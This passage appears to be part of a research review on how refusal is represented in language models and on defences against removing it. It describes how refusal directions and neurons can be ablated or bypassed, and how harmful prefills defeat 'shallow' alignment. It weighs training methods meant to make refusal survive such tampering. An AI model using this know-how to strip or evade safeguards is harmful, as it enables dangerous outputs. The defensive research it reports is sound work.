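Arditi and colleagues described their work as an existence proof, and warned that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Zhao and colleagues later found separate directions for the two, according to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. The harmfulness direction was at the end of the user's instruction, and the refusal direction was at the tokens just after it. A jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Recognising harm comes before refusal, so it doesn't help if the link between them is broken.

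### Several directions and concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, showed that a model can have many directions that control refusal. They searched for them by optimisation, instead of taking differences between averages, in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every direction of the form

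r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are perpendicular directions that each control refusal and none of the λ's is negative. Cones of up to five dimensions turned up in all the models they tested, although directions from the higher-dimensional cones worked less reliably. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions than smaller ones did, perhaps because their vectors are longer and leave more room for distinct directions.

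Suppressing a single direction from the cone of refusal directions could be enough to break refusal, so the cone mostly gives a tamperer more options rather than providing redundancy. A fault tree would therefore place the directions under an OR gate.

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. If r and v are perpendicular, removing the component of a vector h along v leaves r · h unchanged. But the next layer applies non-linear functions to the altered vector, which can change how much the layer adds along r. Wollschläger and colleagues found that suppressing one of two perpendicular refusal directions in Gemma 2 2B weakened the other in later layers.

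They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if suppressing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the model's activations unchanged in every layer. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors line up. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

Wollschläger and colleagues added this standard to their search and found several directions that barely affected each other but still influenced refusal. Each new direction had less effect than those before it. In Gemma 2 2B, refusal weakened further with each extra direction they suppressed, and suppressing four weakened it more than suppressing the direction that Arditi and colleagues' method finds. This looks like the weighted vote described in the previous section, with each direction supplying part of the total, and it suggests that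 refusal has some natural diversity. However, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised every direction towards the same target answers, so the directions may be less distinct than they seem.

Models also refuse for different reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, from declining to help with a crime to pointing out that a question is incomplete, in three models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each kind had its own direction, and the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of these directions made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusals.

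Suppressing the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond the model's abilities, so those refusals must partly depend on something else. But all 11 kinds of refusal also shared a core, and one intervention could disable most refusals. On a common pool of requests, suppressing the direction for any one kind undid at most 14% of Gemma's refusals, while suppressing a single direction derived from all 11 kinds undid 81%.

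### Why different methods pick different parts

If a particular set of components carries refusal, different searches should find roughly the same set. Li and colleagues tested this by running each of several published methods on ten sets of harmful prompts and comparing the ten lists of components each method produced. They measured overlap as the number of components on all ten lists divided by the number on at least one, so identical lists would score 1. Most scores fell between 0.28 and 0.72.

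The overlap scores dropped further when Li and colleagues excluded components that also mattered for ordinary requests. For a method that selects neurons, the overlap in Llama-2-7B-chat fell from 0.62 to 0.16. They concluded that either no well-defined safety region exists or current methods can't reliably find it.

This measure is strict, though, because a component missing from even one list doesn't count as shared. Suppose there are ten lists of 100 components each, with 80 components on every list and the other 20 on each list appearing nowhere else. The overlap is then 80 / (80 + 10 × 20), or about 0.29, even though four-fifths of each list is stable. Lists with a much smaller common core could have the same score, so the score alone doesn't show how much of each list is stable.

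Different lists of neurons can also all be correct, even when a model's refusal is highly concentrated. In the earlier toy example, ten neurons supplied most of the push towards refusal, and removing any six of them stopped it. There are 210 ways to choose six neurons from ten, so two methods could pick different sixes and both find a cut set.

Chen and colleagues found much more stable lists of neurons. When they repeated the training with five random seeds, the resulting lists overlapped by more than 95%. This test varied the training, while Li and colleagues varied the prompts used in the search. A list that stays nearly the same across training runs can still depend on which harmful requests the researcher used.

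The neurons that matter for safety also matter for other things. When Chen and colleagues trained models separately to be harmless and to be helpful, about 15,000 of the top neurons were the same. They then copied the activations of these shared neurons from the helpful version of each model into the harmless one. All three models became more helpful and less safe, and copying in the other direction had the opposite effect. The same neurons seem to serve both purposes with different patterns of activity. Deleting them would probably damage helpfulness too, so a tamperer has less reason to target them than a list of "safety neurons" might suggest.

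### What ablation does to the rest of the network

To test whether a model needs a component to refuse, researchers must replace that component's output with something else. Zero is the simplest replacement, but many components rarely output zero in normal use, so later layers receive vectors unlike those they received in training. Researchers can instead use the component's average output or its output on unrelated text.

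How parts of a model are removed can change the result. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that setting a useful attention head's output to zero could raise the model's score for the correct next token. Removing many parts at once can also make a model's text incoherent, so *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* removes at most 3% of heads when it tests what the altered models write.

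Even a small ablation changes what the remaining parts do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a seven-billion-parameter model prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what it adds to the score of the model's preferred next token. Its total effect is how far that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt.

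The total effect of ablating a layer should be at least as large as its direct effect, since later layers also lose an input. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. For instance, when the researchers ablated attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads, and it is also known as self-repair. It was surprising because the model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages backups to develop.

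Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect in single heads, on ordinary text and in several families of models. They defined it as

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. For the same head, the compensation might be almost zero on one token and exceed the head's original contribution on another.

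Some of this compensation comes from rescaling rather than from a backup component. Before predicting a token, a model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head tends to make the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. If the stream shrinks by 2% and the correct token had a score of 15, rescaling adds about 0.3 back to that score. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling might account for 30% of self-repair.

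### Backups and counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like self-repair is opposition that already exists in the intact model. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to a score and a later neuron, which responds to the first, subtracts 1. Removing the first neuron takes away 3, but the second then stops subtracting 1, so the score falls by only 2. No component has taken over the first neuron's job, though the smaller drop makes it look as if a backup has. Ahmad and colleagues call the second neuron a counterweight.

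To tell counterweights from backups, they varied the strength of a signal instead of just deleting it. They describe a later component's contribution as

E(λ) = a + γλ

where λ is the strength of the earlier signal. It is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. The constant a is what the component contributes regardless of the signal, and a negative γ marks a counterweight. A backup that waited for a failure would show a flat line and then a jump, whereas a counterweight changes steadily.

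Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models with seven to nine billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also gave good predictions at held-out strengths. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda had estimated, though the tasks and methods were different. The proportion of counterweights may not be typical of models, because the researchers selected components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood.

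Their scale also shows why testing whether a model needs a component to refuse can mislead. Setting the component's output to zero might remove only part of its signal on one prompt and reverse the signal on another. If reversing a neuron's signal stops a model from refusing, the model may still not need that neuron, because it might have kept refusing with the neuron missing.

None of these self-repair experiments tested refusal. The most direct evidence on refusal comes from Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), who studied sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*. They collected features whose joint removal stopped the models refusing, then checked which of them were initially active. In Llama, 77 of the 110 features were initially inactive, as were 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma.

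When the researchers removed only the active features, Llama gave harmful answers to 372 of 861 prompts and Gemma to 103. When they also removed the dormant features, those counts rose to about 600 for Llama and 280 for Gemma. Prakash and colleagues concluded that the dormant features become active when earlier ones become inactive.

A counterweight does not easily explain this, because an inactive feature exerts no opposition that could be removed. But sparse-autoencoder features stay at zero until their input passes a threshold, so a gradual change earlier in the network could also look like something switching on. Varying the strength of the signal, as Ahmad and colleagues did, could help separate the two explanations for refusal.

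The difference matters to a defender because a backup can keep a model refusing after other parts have failed, while a counterweight softens the loss of a signal but may have been weakening refusal all along. Even real backups don't help when an attacker suppresses a direction they share with the active features. Llama's backups were also far from complete. With them in place, ablation still raised the share of prompts it answered from 8% to 43%.

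Joad and colleagues suggest that models with 70 billion parameters or more may have more natural redundancy. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) found that a 320-billion-parameter model kept part of its refusal behavior after they removed every direction they had fitted. Arditi and colleagues' results show no consistent benefit from size up to 72 billion parameters. Without a system prompt, suppressing one direction gave an attack success rate of 79.9% in the smallest Llama 2 model and 62.9% in the largest, but in Qwen the rate was 74.8% at 7 billion parameters and 79.2% at 72 billion.

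## Why ordinary safety training concentrates refusal

Refusal often ends up concentrated in a few components, even though safety training doesn't reward a model for this. One likely reason is that the refusals in training data are alike. Most are short, and most start with the same few words.

### Refusal in the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable".

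The researchers then tested base models, which had gone through no safety training. Llama 2's base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma's base version, the same opening cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary text, people who start by apologising rarely go on to give the instructions, and a base model has already learned that pattern. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than how its answers begin.

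Qi and colleagues use the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that changes a model's predictions mainly for the first few tokens of its answer. They tested for it by comparing, token by token, how the base and chat versions of each model predicted the same harmful answers. The predictions differed most at the first few tokens and much less after that.

A simple calculation shows why a shallow change is enough to lower the measured risk. The probability of a harmful answer is

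P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token)

Suppose a model produces the first token of a harmful answer with probability 0.5 and then finishes the answer with probability 0.9, for a total probability of 0.45. Training can reduce the total to 0.0009 by cutting the first probability to 0.001 and leaving the second at 0.9. If something then gets the answer past its first token, the model is as likely to finish it as before.

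Neither of the usual training steps teaches the model to stop partway through a harmful answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates refusals that people wrote, and people don't naturally write an answer that starts to explain a crime and then breaks off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model gets scores for its own answers. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets no penalty for what it would have written after it.

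For example, when Llama-2-7B-Chat had to continue from the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time. With the first 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%. Qi and colleagues then trained the model on 256 "safety recovery examples", half of the time placing the refusal after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The two rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%, while the model's win rate against an older model on ordinary requests fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

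The link between detecting harm and refusing is shallow, but a model can detect that an answer is harmful long after its opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that if researchers stop partway through an answer and insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, the activations at those tokens clearly separate harmful answers from harmless ones. The separation grows as the answer gets longer.

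A model that can refuse at more points in an answer may still lack redundancy inside the network, because the same neurons and the same direction could produce the refusal at the first token and at the fortieth. *ShallowDefend* (2026) moves the decision instead of repeating it, by training a model to write an assessment and a decision before answering. The effect of training is then spread across the assessment and peaks near the decision. This removes the dependence on a stock opening, but the decision controls everything after it, so it could become a new single point of failure.

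### Small changes that bypass a capability

Safety training also seems to change a model's weights very little. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used direct preference optimisation to make GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, write less toxic text. Training on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations lowered its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208.

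Before safety training, some of the model's neurons pushed it towards insults and obscenities. Training barely changed these neurons' weights, and every set of weights in the model kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original values. Small changes across many layers shifted the residual stream so that it activated the toxic neurons less, but the neurons could still produce toxic text if something activated them.

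Lee and colleagues attributed most of the reduction in toxicity to a small group of toxic neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this explanation in GPT-2 medium and three newer models with two to eight billion parameters. They set the toxic neurons' activations in each original model to their average values after training, which reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction. The rest came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. Slightly more than half of these neurons moved the output away from toxicity, and the others moved it towards toxicity.

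Here, many components contribute to one direction. Yang and colleagues measured each neuron's contribution along a single direction in activation space that separates toxic from non-toxic text. Subtracting that direction from the activations lowered toxicity in all four models without any training. The direction is a coupling factor for all of these neurons. However, both studies measured toxic language, and a model can learn to avoid toxic language without learning to refuse requests.

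In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied refusal in small models trained on an artificial language, and checked several findings on Llama 2 and Llama 3. They subtracted the feed-forward weights before safety training from those after it. The difference responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones, and its output pointed in directions that the original weights barely used. Adding a larger multiple of this difference made the models refuse more reliably.

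A small change that is separate from the rest of the network and active only on unsafe inputs is convenient for a developer because it leaves the model's other abilities intact. For the same reason, it may be easy to remove without much damage. Jain and colleagues also found that safety training left one dominant direction in the activations on unsafe inputs, accounting for about 62% of their variation, compared with 12% for safe inputs. But they had used the same token for every refusal in the artificial language, to imitate how little real refusals vary, so we can't tell from their experiment whether more varied refusals would have the same effect.

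### When most refusals start with the same word

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers an explanation that connects the wording of refusals to the direction inside the model. It starts from the training loss on the first token of a refusal:

loss = −log P(target token)

A language model has an output vector u for every token in its vocabulary, and it gives a token a higher score the more closely the final activation lines up with that token's vector. To reduce the loss, training pushes the final activation by an amount proportional to

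u(target) − Σ P(token) · u(token)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The push is towards the target token's vector and away from the average of the tokens the model currently predicts.

If every refusal starts with "I", the first term is the same for requests about malware, poisons and fraud. The second term varies with the request, but unless it cancels or outweighs the first, all the pushes point in much the same direction. Training on thousands of different harmful requests then keeps moving the activations along one line.

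Stable rank measures how concentrated such a set of vectors is. Put the vectors in a matrix M, one per row, and let σ₁, σ₂ and so on be its singular values, from largest to smallest. Then

stable rank of M = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The stable rank is the total squared length of all the rows divided by the largest part of that total that lies along any one direction. It is 1 if all the rows lie on one line and 4 if they are spread equally over four perpendicular directions. Ordinary rank counts every direction in which the rows differ at all, but tiny differences barely raise the stable rank. For the variation that Jain and colleagues measured, the stable rank is 1 / 0.62, or about 1.6, on unsafe inputs and about 8.3 on safe ones.

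Labunets proves a simple lemma about the targets. Write the first token of each refusal as a row with a 1 in that token's column and 0 everywhere else. With N refusals, the total squared length is N, because each row has length 1. Rows for different tokens are perpendicular, so the most that lies along one direction is the number of refusals that start with the commonest token. Dividing gives

stable rank of the targets = N / (count of the commonest first token) = 1 / (its frequency)

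If 80 of 100 refusals start with the same token, the stable rank is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. If the refusals are split equally among four first tokens, it is 1 / 0.25 = 4.

The formula depends only on the share of refusals that use the most common opening. If that share is 80%, the result is 1.25 whether the other 20% use one alternative or twenty. A developer therefore gains almost nothing by adding a few rare variants. Changing later words doesn't help either, so "I cannot", "I apologize" and "I am unable" count as one opening because they all start with "I". If a model's training refusals resembled the answers that Qi and colleagues collected, the stable rank of its targets would be no more than about 1.04.

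### From the last layer to the middle ones

The lemma describes the targets, but the refusal direction that researchers suppress is usually in the middle layers. Training signals pass backwards through every layer in between, and each layer may stretch some directions more than others. Labunets proves that one layer can multiply or divide the stable rank by at most the square of the layer's condition number, which is the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest.

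This bound is too loose to be very useful. Even if the ratio were only 2 in each layer, the stable rank could change by a factor of 4⁸, or 65,536, over eight layers. The proof also assumes that a layer has the same effect on every prompt, which isn't true of attention. Experiments are therefore needed to show how far the prediction holds.

Labunets tested the idea that the first refusal examples create the direction that controls refusal. The test used OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, a 16-layer model with one billion parameters, because the Allen Institute for AI has also released versions from earlier stages of its training. The base version hardly refused anything. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all the test prompts and had a direction that controlled refusal. Later training left the direction almost unchanged, although suppressing it then removed more refusals.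 These results fit the idea, but the versions also differ in their data and training methods, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

To see how training moves activations, Labunets took one tiny training step on one prompt at a time, recorded the change and restored the weights. Steps towards a refusal moved the activations along the refusal direction, while steps towards a compliant answer or random English words moved them the opposite way. The changes had stable ranks of about 1 to 3 across 60 prompts, close to those of the model's existing refusal activations. In layer 7, one of the layers where suppression works best, the match was weaker beyond the main direction, and the overlap there depended more on the choice of prompts than on whether the target was a refusal.

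In another experiment, Labunets paired 80 harmful prompts with refusals whose first tokens came from a pool of 1 to 16. As the pool grew, the stable rank of the gradients (the training signals) rose in the last layer, layer 15, and in the layers before it. It was between 1.9 and 2.5 times as high in layer 7 as in layer 15, so the added variety persisted as the gradients passed back through eight layers.

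The numbers carried over less well. The stable rank in layer 7 ranged from half to nearly twice that of the original targets. When Labunets measured the changes that training steps made to the activations, instead of the gradients, the stable rank fell slightly going back through the layers, to an average of 0.83 times its value in layer 15. More varied openings seem to produce more varied changes in the middle of the network, but four equally common openings won't necessarily give a stable rank of 4 there.

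The most direct test was to train the model on new refusals. Labunets took 40 harmless chemistry questions that the model did not already tend to refuse, and trained separate copies to refuse them with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, used equally often. To make the comparison fair, Labunets stopped training each copy when it first refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained with more openings had higher stable ranks and lost fewer refusals when Labunets suppressed a single direction. Across all of training, the largest loss was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16.

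These results come from one small model, English prompts and sets of no more than 80 examples. The theory covers only supervised training and only the first token, so it does not directly apply to preference optimisation or the rest of the refusal. Labunets also tested suppressing only one direction. A model whose refusals use three directions would do better on that test even if suppressing all three were nearly as easy as suppressing one. Labunets does not regard varied refusals as a complete defence.

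### Refusals that explain themselves

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues had already tried to protect refusal by changing only the training data. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), they replaced short refusals with longer ones that contain a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal, and a brief ethical reason. For example, when asked about forging email addresses for a phishing scam, the retrained model explains what email spoofing is, declines to help, and then describes the harm phishing does.

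They used GPT-4o to write these extended refusals for 4,289 harmful prompts and added 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers to keep the models useful. They then fine-tuned three models and suppressed a refusal direction in each. This was a recomputed test, meaning that they searched for a new direction in each retrained model instead of reusing the original model's. They chose the direction that reduced refusal most while keeping at least 70% of answers coherent.

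| Model | Original: refusal before → after suppression | Extended refusals: before → after suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% |

The original models lost 78 to 80 percentage points, while the retrained ones lost at most 9.1. Retraining lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Suppressing the direction also harmed the retrained models' other abilities more than the originals', which makes the altered models less useful to a tamperer. The retrained Llama 2 lost another 4.6 points on MMLU, and only 89.1% of its answers were still coherent.

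Abu Shairah and colleagues think extended refusals spread the safety signal over more dimensions. Their evidence is the distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, which suppression reduced less in the retrained models. But this can't be the whole explanation, because after suppression the distance was larger in the original Llama 2 (83.3), which had mostly stopped refusing, than in the retrained version (61.0), which still refused.

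The experiment also changed several things at once. The retrained models had seen thousands of additional refusals, and the experiment had no comparison group trained on the same prompts with short refusals, so some of the benefit may come from the extra safety training. Extended refusals are longer and also have varied openings, since overviews of phishing and shoplifting will usually start with different words. On Labunets's account, the varied openings alone should help.

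Another possibility is that extended refusals shift the decision to refuse to a later point, which the test didn't cover. The researchers estimated each direction from activations on the prompt, just before the answer begins, which is sensible for a model that refuses with its first word. In a model that starts with a neutral overview, the decision might occur only several sentences later, using a direction that is just as concentrated but doesn't show up in activations on the prompt.

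Later work hasn't settled the matter. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, list extended refusals among earlier defences and note that the original test used one type of attack, no rival defences and no repeated training runs. They compared seven defences on eight models but didn't include extended refusals. Six of the seven were earlier methods by other researchers, and each of these scored worse than no defence on at least one model, on a measure that combined safety with usefulness. The seventh was a competing method that Brugere and colleagues were promoting, but their results are a reason not to assume that success on three models will carry over to others.

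### Separate mechanisms or a wider one

Varied wording in refusals provides redundancy only if the model has learned several mechanisms, each of which can detect a harmful request and refuse it without the others. The model might instead learn a single mechanism that detects harm and then selects one of several wordings, which would still leave a single point of failure. Either outcome would raise the stable rank, which measures how widely the activations spread, not whether they have a common cause.

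Some evidence supports the second possibility. Joad and colleagues compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that the choice of direction mostly affected the wording. Varied openings could similarly produce directions that differ in how the model refuses but share whatever makes it refuse.

How developers assign the openings may also matter. If each harmful request in a large training set gets one of four openings at random, the model can't predict which one a new request will get, so its best option is to give each a 25% probability. It can do that with the same pattern of activations for every harmful request. Individual training updates push the activations in four directions, but the average push is towards the mean of the four output vectors, which is a single direction. Labunets's 40 questions were few enough for a model to memorise which opening went with which question, so the benefit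 could be smaller at the scale of real safety training.

Extended refusals avoid this problem because their openings depend on the request. However, a model already represents a request's topic in order to answer it, so the extra variety might reflect the topic and have little to do with refusing.

A more informative test would suppress the directions one at a time and in combination to see whether the rest can still trigger refusal. If refusal survives until the last direction is suppressed, each direction can trigger it alone. If refusal weakens a little with each one suppressed, the directions all contribute to a single combined signal, and varied wording has made the smallest cut set larger without adding an independent mechanism. Neither Labunets nor Abu Shairah and colleagues ran this test, so their results are compatible with both explanations.

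## Training refusal to survive the loss of neurons

Developers can also train for redundancy directly, rather than relying on varied refusals to produce it. Several methods from 2026 make the loss of neurons part of the training. In the basic version, developers find the neurons that refusal depends on most, switch them off, and train the rest of the network to refuse without them. They switch the neurons back on after training, so the released model has both its original refusal neurons and whatever the others have learned. It takes no more compute to run than before.

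### What switching off a neuron does to training

If the developer holds a neuron's activation at zero during training, changing that neuron's weights cannot make a refusal more likely, so training has to change other weights.

The earlier toy model shows what this could achieve. It refuses if its neurons' contributions add up to at least 6. The ten strong neurons contribute 0.8 each, and the 990 weak ones contribute 2 in total. Suppose training with the strong neurons off raises the weak neurons' total to 8. When the strong neurons are turned back on, the overall total is 16.

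The size of the smallest cut set now depends on how the weak neurons share that 8. If they share it equally, a tamperer has to remove the ten strong neurons and 248 others, or 258 in all. But if ten of the weak neurons contribute 0.6 each and the other 980 share the remaining 2, removing 14 neurons is enough. Training would then have created a second small group of neurons that refusal depends on, instead of spreading refusal across many.

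### Four methods and a variant

SafeNeuron, the simplest of the methods, keeps the important neurons active during training. It finds the neurons whose activations differ most between harmful and harmless prompts, freezes their weights, and trains the other weights by direct preference optimisation with the usual loss. Because the frozen neurons still help to produce every refusal, the rest of the network is never trained to refuse without them.

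Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, do switch the neurons off. Their method, Distributed Safety Alignment (DSA), estimates how much worse the model would become at refusing if it lost each neuron. The 8,000 neurons with the highest estimates, about 1.5% of those in Qwen2.5-7B, stay off throughout training. DSA also applies dropout to the rest, so that each remaining neuron has a 15% chance of being off at any given token. Training changes only the feed-forward weights, and it minimises

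loss = L(refusals) + 0.5 · L(helpful answers)

where each L adds up −log P(token) over the tokens of the target answer. The model makes both kinds of prediction with neurons missing.

The dropout is there to stop a second small group from forming. Let cⱼ be neuron j's contribution to refusal and p the chance of dropping it. DSA scales up the surviving contributions by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average total the same, but the total now varies at random:

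variance of the total = p / (1 − p) · Σ cⱼ²

Variance depends on the squares of the contributions, so a few large contributions produce far more variance than many small ones with the same total. In the toy model with its strong neurons off, the total of 8 would typically vary by about 0.1 if the weak neurons shared it equally, and by about 0.8 if ten of them supplied most of it. An unusually low total raises the loss by more than an unusually high one reduces it, so training favours spreading the total evenly across the weak neurons.

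Mask2Shield switches neurons off only for harmful requests. Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mask2Shield*, choose the neurons with small classifiers that tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They then train on pairs of requests. For the harmful request, the chosen neurons are off for the first 50 tokens of the answer, and the model has to produce a refusal. For the harmless one, every neuron is on, and the model has to match a frozen copy of the original model, known as the teacher. The loss is

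loss = 5 · L(refusals, neurons off) + 0.5 · L(match)

L(match) = average over tokens of Σ P_teacher(v) · log( P_teacher(v) / P_student(v) )

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. L(match) is zero if the trained model, the student, gives every possible next token the same probability as the teacher does. Ying and colleagues needed only 600 pairs, and most of their training runs took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

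*Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) introduces ABS-Align, which switches the neurons off gradually. It ranks neurons by how differently they respond to closely matched harmful and harmless prompts, and freezes the highest-ranked ones, about 5% of the total. It switches off the most important fifth of these at the start and another fifth every 200 training steps until all of them are off. Training again uses the direct preference optimisation loss, on 1,000 pairs of answers plus some ordinary requests.

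Dashtbani and Dmitrienko chose this schedule because removing all the targeted neurons at once would leave a model that barely refuses and is worse at other tasks, which makes it harder to retrain. Removing the least important neurons first would leave a model that still refuses well, so it would have little to learn.

In all four methods, the developer chooses the neurons once, before training. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, instead search again every 200 steps, so that neurons that take over refusal also go off in their turn. Their safety loss has three parts:

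loss = L(refusals, all neurons on) + L(refusals, neurons off) + L(consistency)

The third part penalises differences between the model's predictions with and without the neurons. NeuronGuard adds this loss to the loss for whatever task a developer is fine-tuning the model on.

### Searching again after training

A defended model would easily pass a test that removed only the neurons on the training list, because it was trained to refuse without them. The main results therefore come from recomputed tests, in which researchers search the defended model again for its critical neurons. Xie and colleagues and Ying and colleagues ran such tests with the same public set of 313 harmful prompts and counted the harmful answers.

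Across ten models, Mask2Shield reduced the count from a range of 80–279 to a range of 1–44. DSA reduced it from 279 to 9 in Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the counts for the eight models that both teams tested.

| Model | DSA: undefended → defended | Mask2Shield: undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 248 → 30 | 253 → 2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 252 → 10 | 260 → 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 279 → 9 | 279 → 35 |
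| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 → 18 | 270 → 44 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 210 → 37 | 265 → 4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 176 → 7 | 236 → 7 |
| Gemma-7B | 62 → 11 | 210 → 30 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 273 → 3 | 273 → 1 |

These figures can't show which method is better. The two teams got different results even for the same undefended models. The difference was most striking for Gemma-7B, which gave 62 harmful answers in one paper and 210 in the other. Both teams combined the same two ways of scoring neurons, but Xie and colleagues removed a fixed number, about 3,700, while Ying and colleagues used SafeNeuron's published code and settings.

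SafeNeuron's results are much less consistent. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, Qwen2.5-7B gave 183 harmful answers after SafeNeuron training and 245 after ordinary preference optimisation. Llama-3.2-3B gave 20 and 22 respectively, and Gemma-7B gave 23 with either method. Freezing the important neurons evidently doesn't always enable the others to replace them.

Strengthening the important neurons helps even less, because a tamperer can still remove them. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* introduces SN-Tune, which further trains the neurons that already matter for safety. Qwen2.5-7B trained with SN-Tune still gave 273 harmful answers, hardly fewer than the undefended model's 279.

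A tamperer who knows about the defence could remove more neurons. Xie and colleagues repeated the search on Qwen2.5-7B after each round of removal. The number of harmful answers rose from 9 to 38 after about 7,400 removals and to 39 after about 10,200. In a separate test, they removed neurons until refusal had weakened by a fixed amount, which took 183 neurons in the original model and 8,004 in the defended one. They do not say how large that amount was, but it may have been fairly small, since the model still refused most requests after 10,200 removals.

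Dashtbani and Dmitrienko raised the limit on neuron removal from 5% to 15% of neurons. They scored each answer from 0, for a refusal or a useless reply, to 1, for specific and convincing help. For each prompt, they counted the highest score from any round of removal.

| Model | Undefended, 5% removed | ABS-Align, 5% removed | ABS-Align, 15% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
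| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

All four defended models did better with 15% of their neurons missing than the originals did with 5% missing. Llama-3.2-3B was the weakest both times.

Removing many neurons also damages the model, which limits what a tamperer can gain. When Ying and colleagues removed the top 2% of neurons from a defended Llama-3.2-1B, it gave 11 harmful answers and all its output was still meaningful. At 5%, it gave 18 harmful answers, but only 68% of its output was meaningful, and at 10% none of its output was meaningful.

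### Weak cases and costs

The result of a neuron-removal test can depend heavily on how the test chooses neurons. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko compared ABS-Align with Circuit Breaker, an earlier method that trains a model to disrupt its internal representations of harmful answers. In Llama-3-8B, Circuit Breaker did well on the test in the table above, scoring 0.16 to ABS-Align's 0.11. On a second test, which chose neurons differently, Circuit Breaker scored 0.79, almost as bad as the undefended model's 0.84, while ABS-Align scored 0.03.

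ABS-Align's results were also uneven. On the second test, it reduced the score only from 0.79 to 0.37 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.89 to 0.44 in Qwen-3-4B. The first test used the same search that had chosen the neurons for training, so it may overstate ABS-Align's strength. DSA and Mask2Shield avoided this problem in their main tests by using different searches for training and testing.

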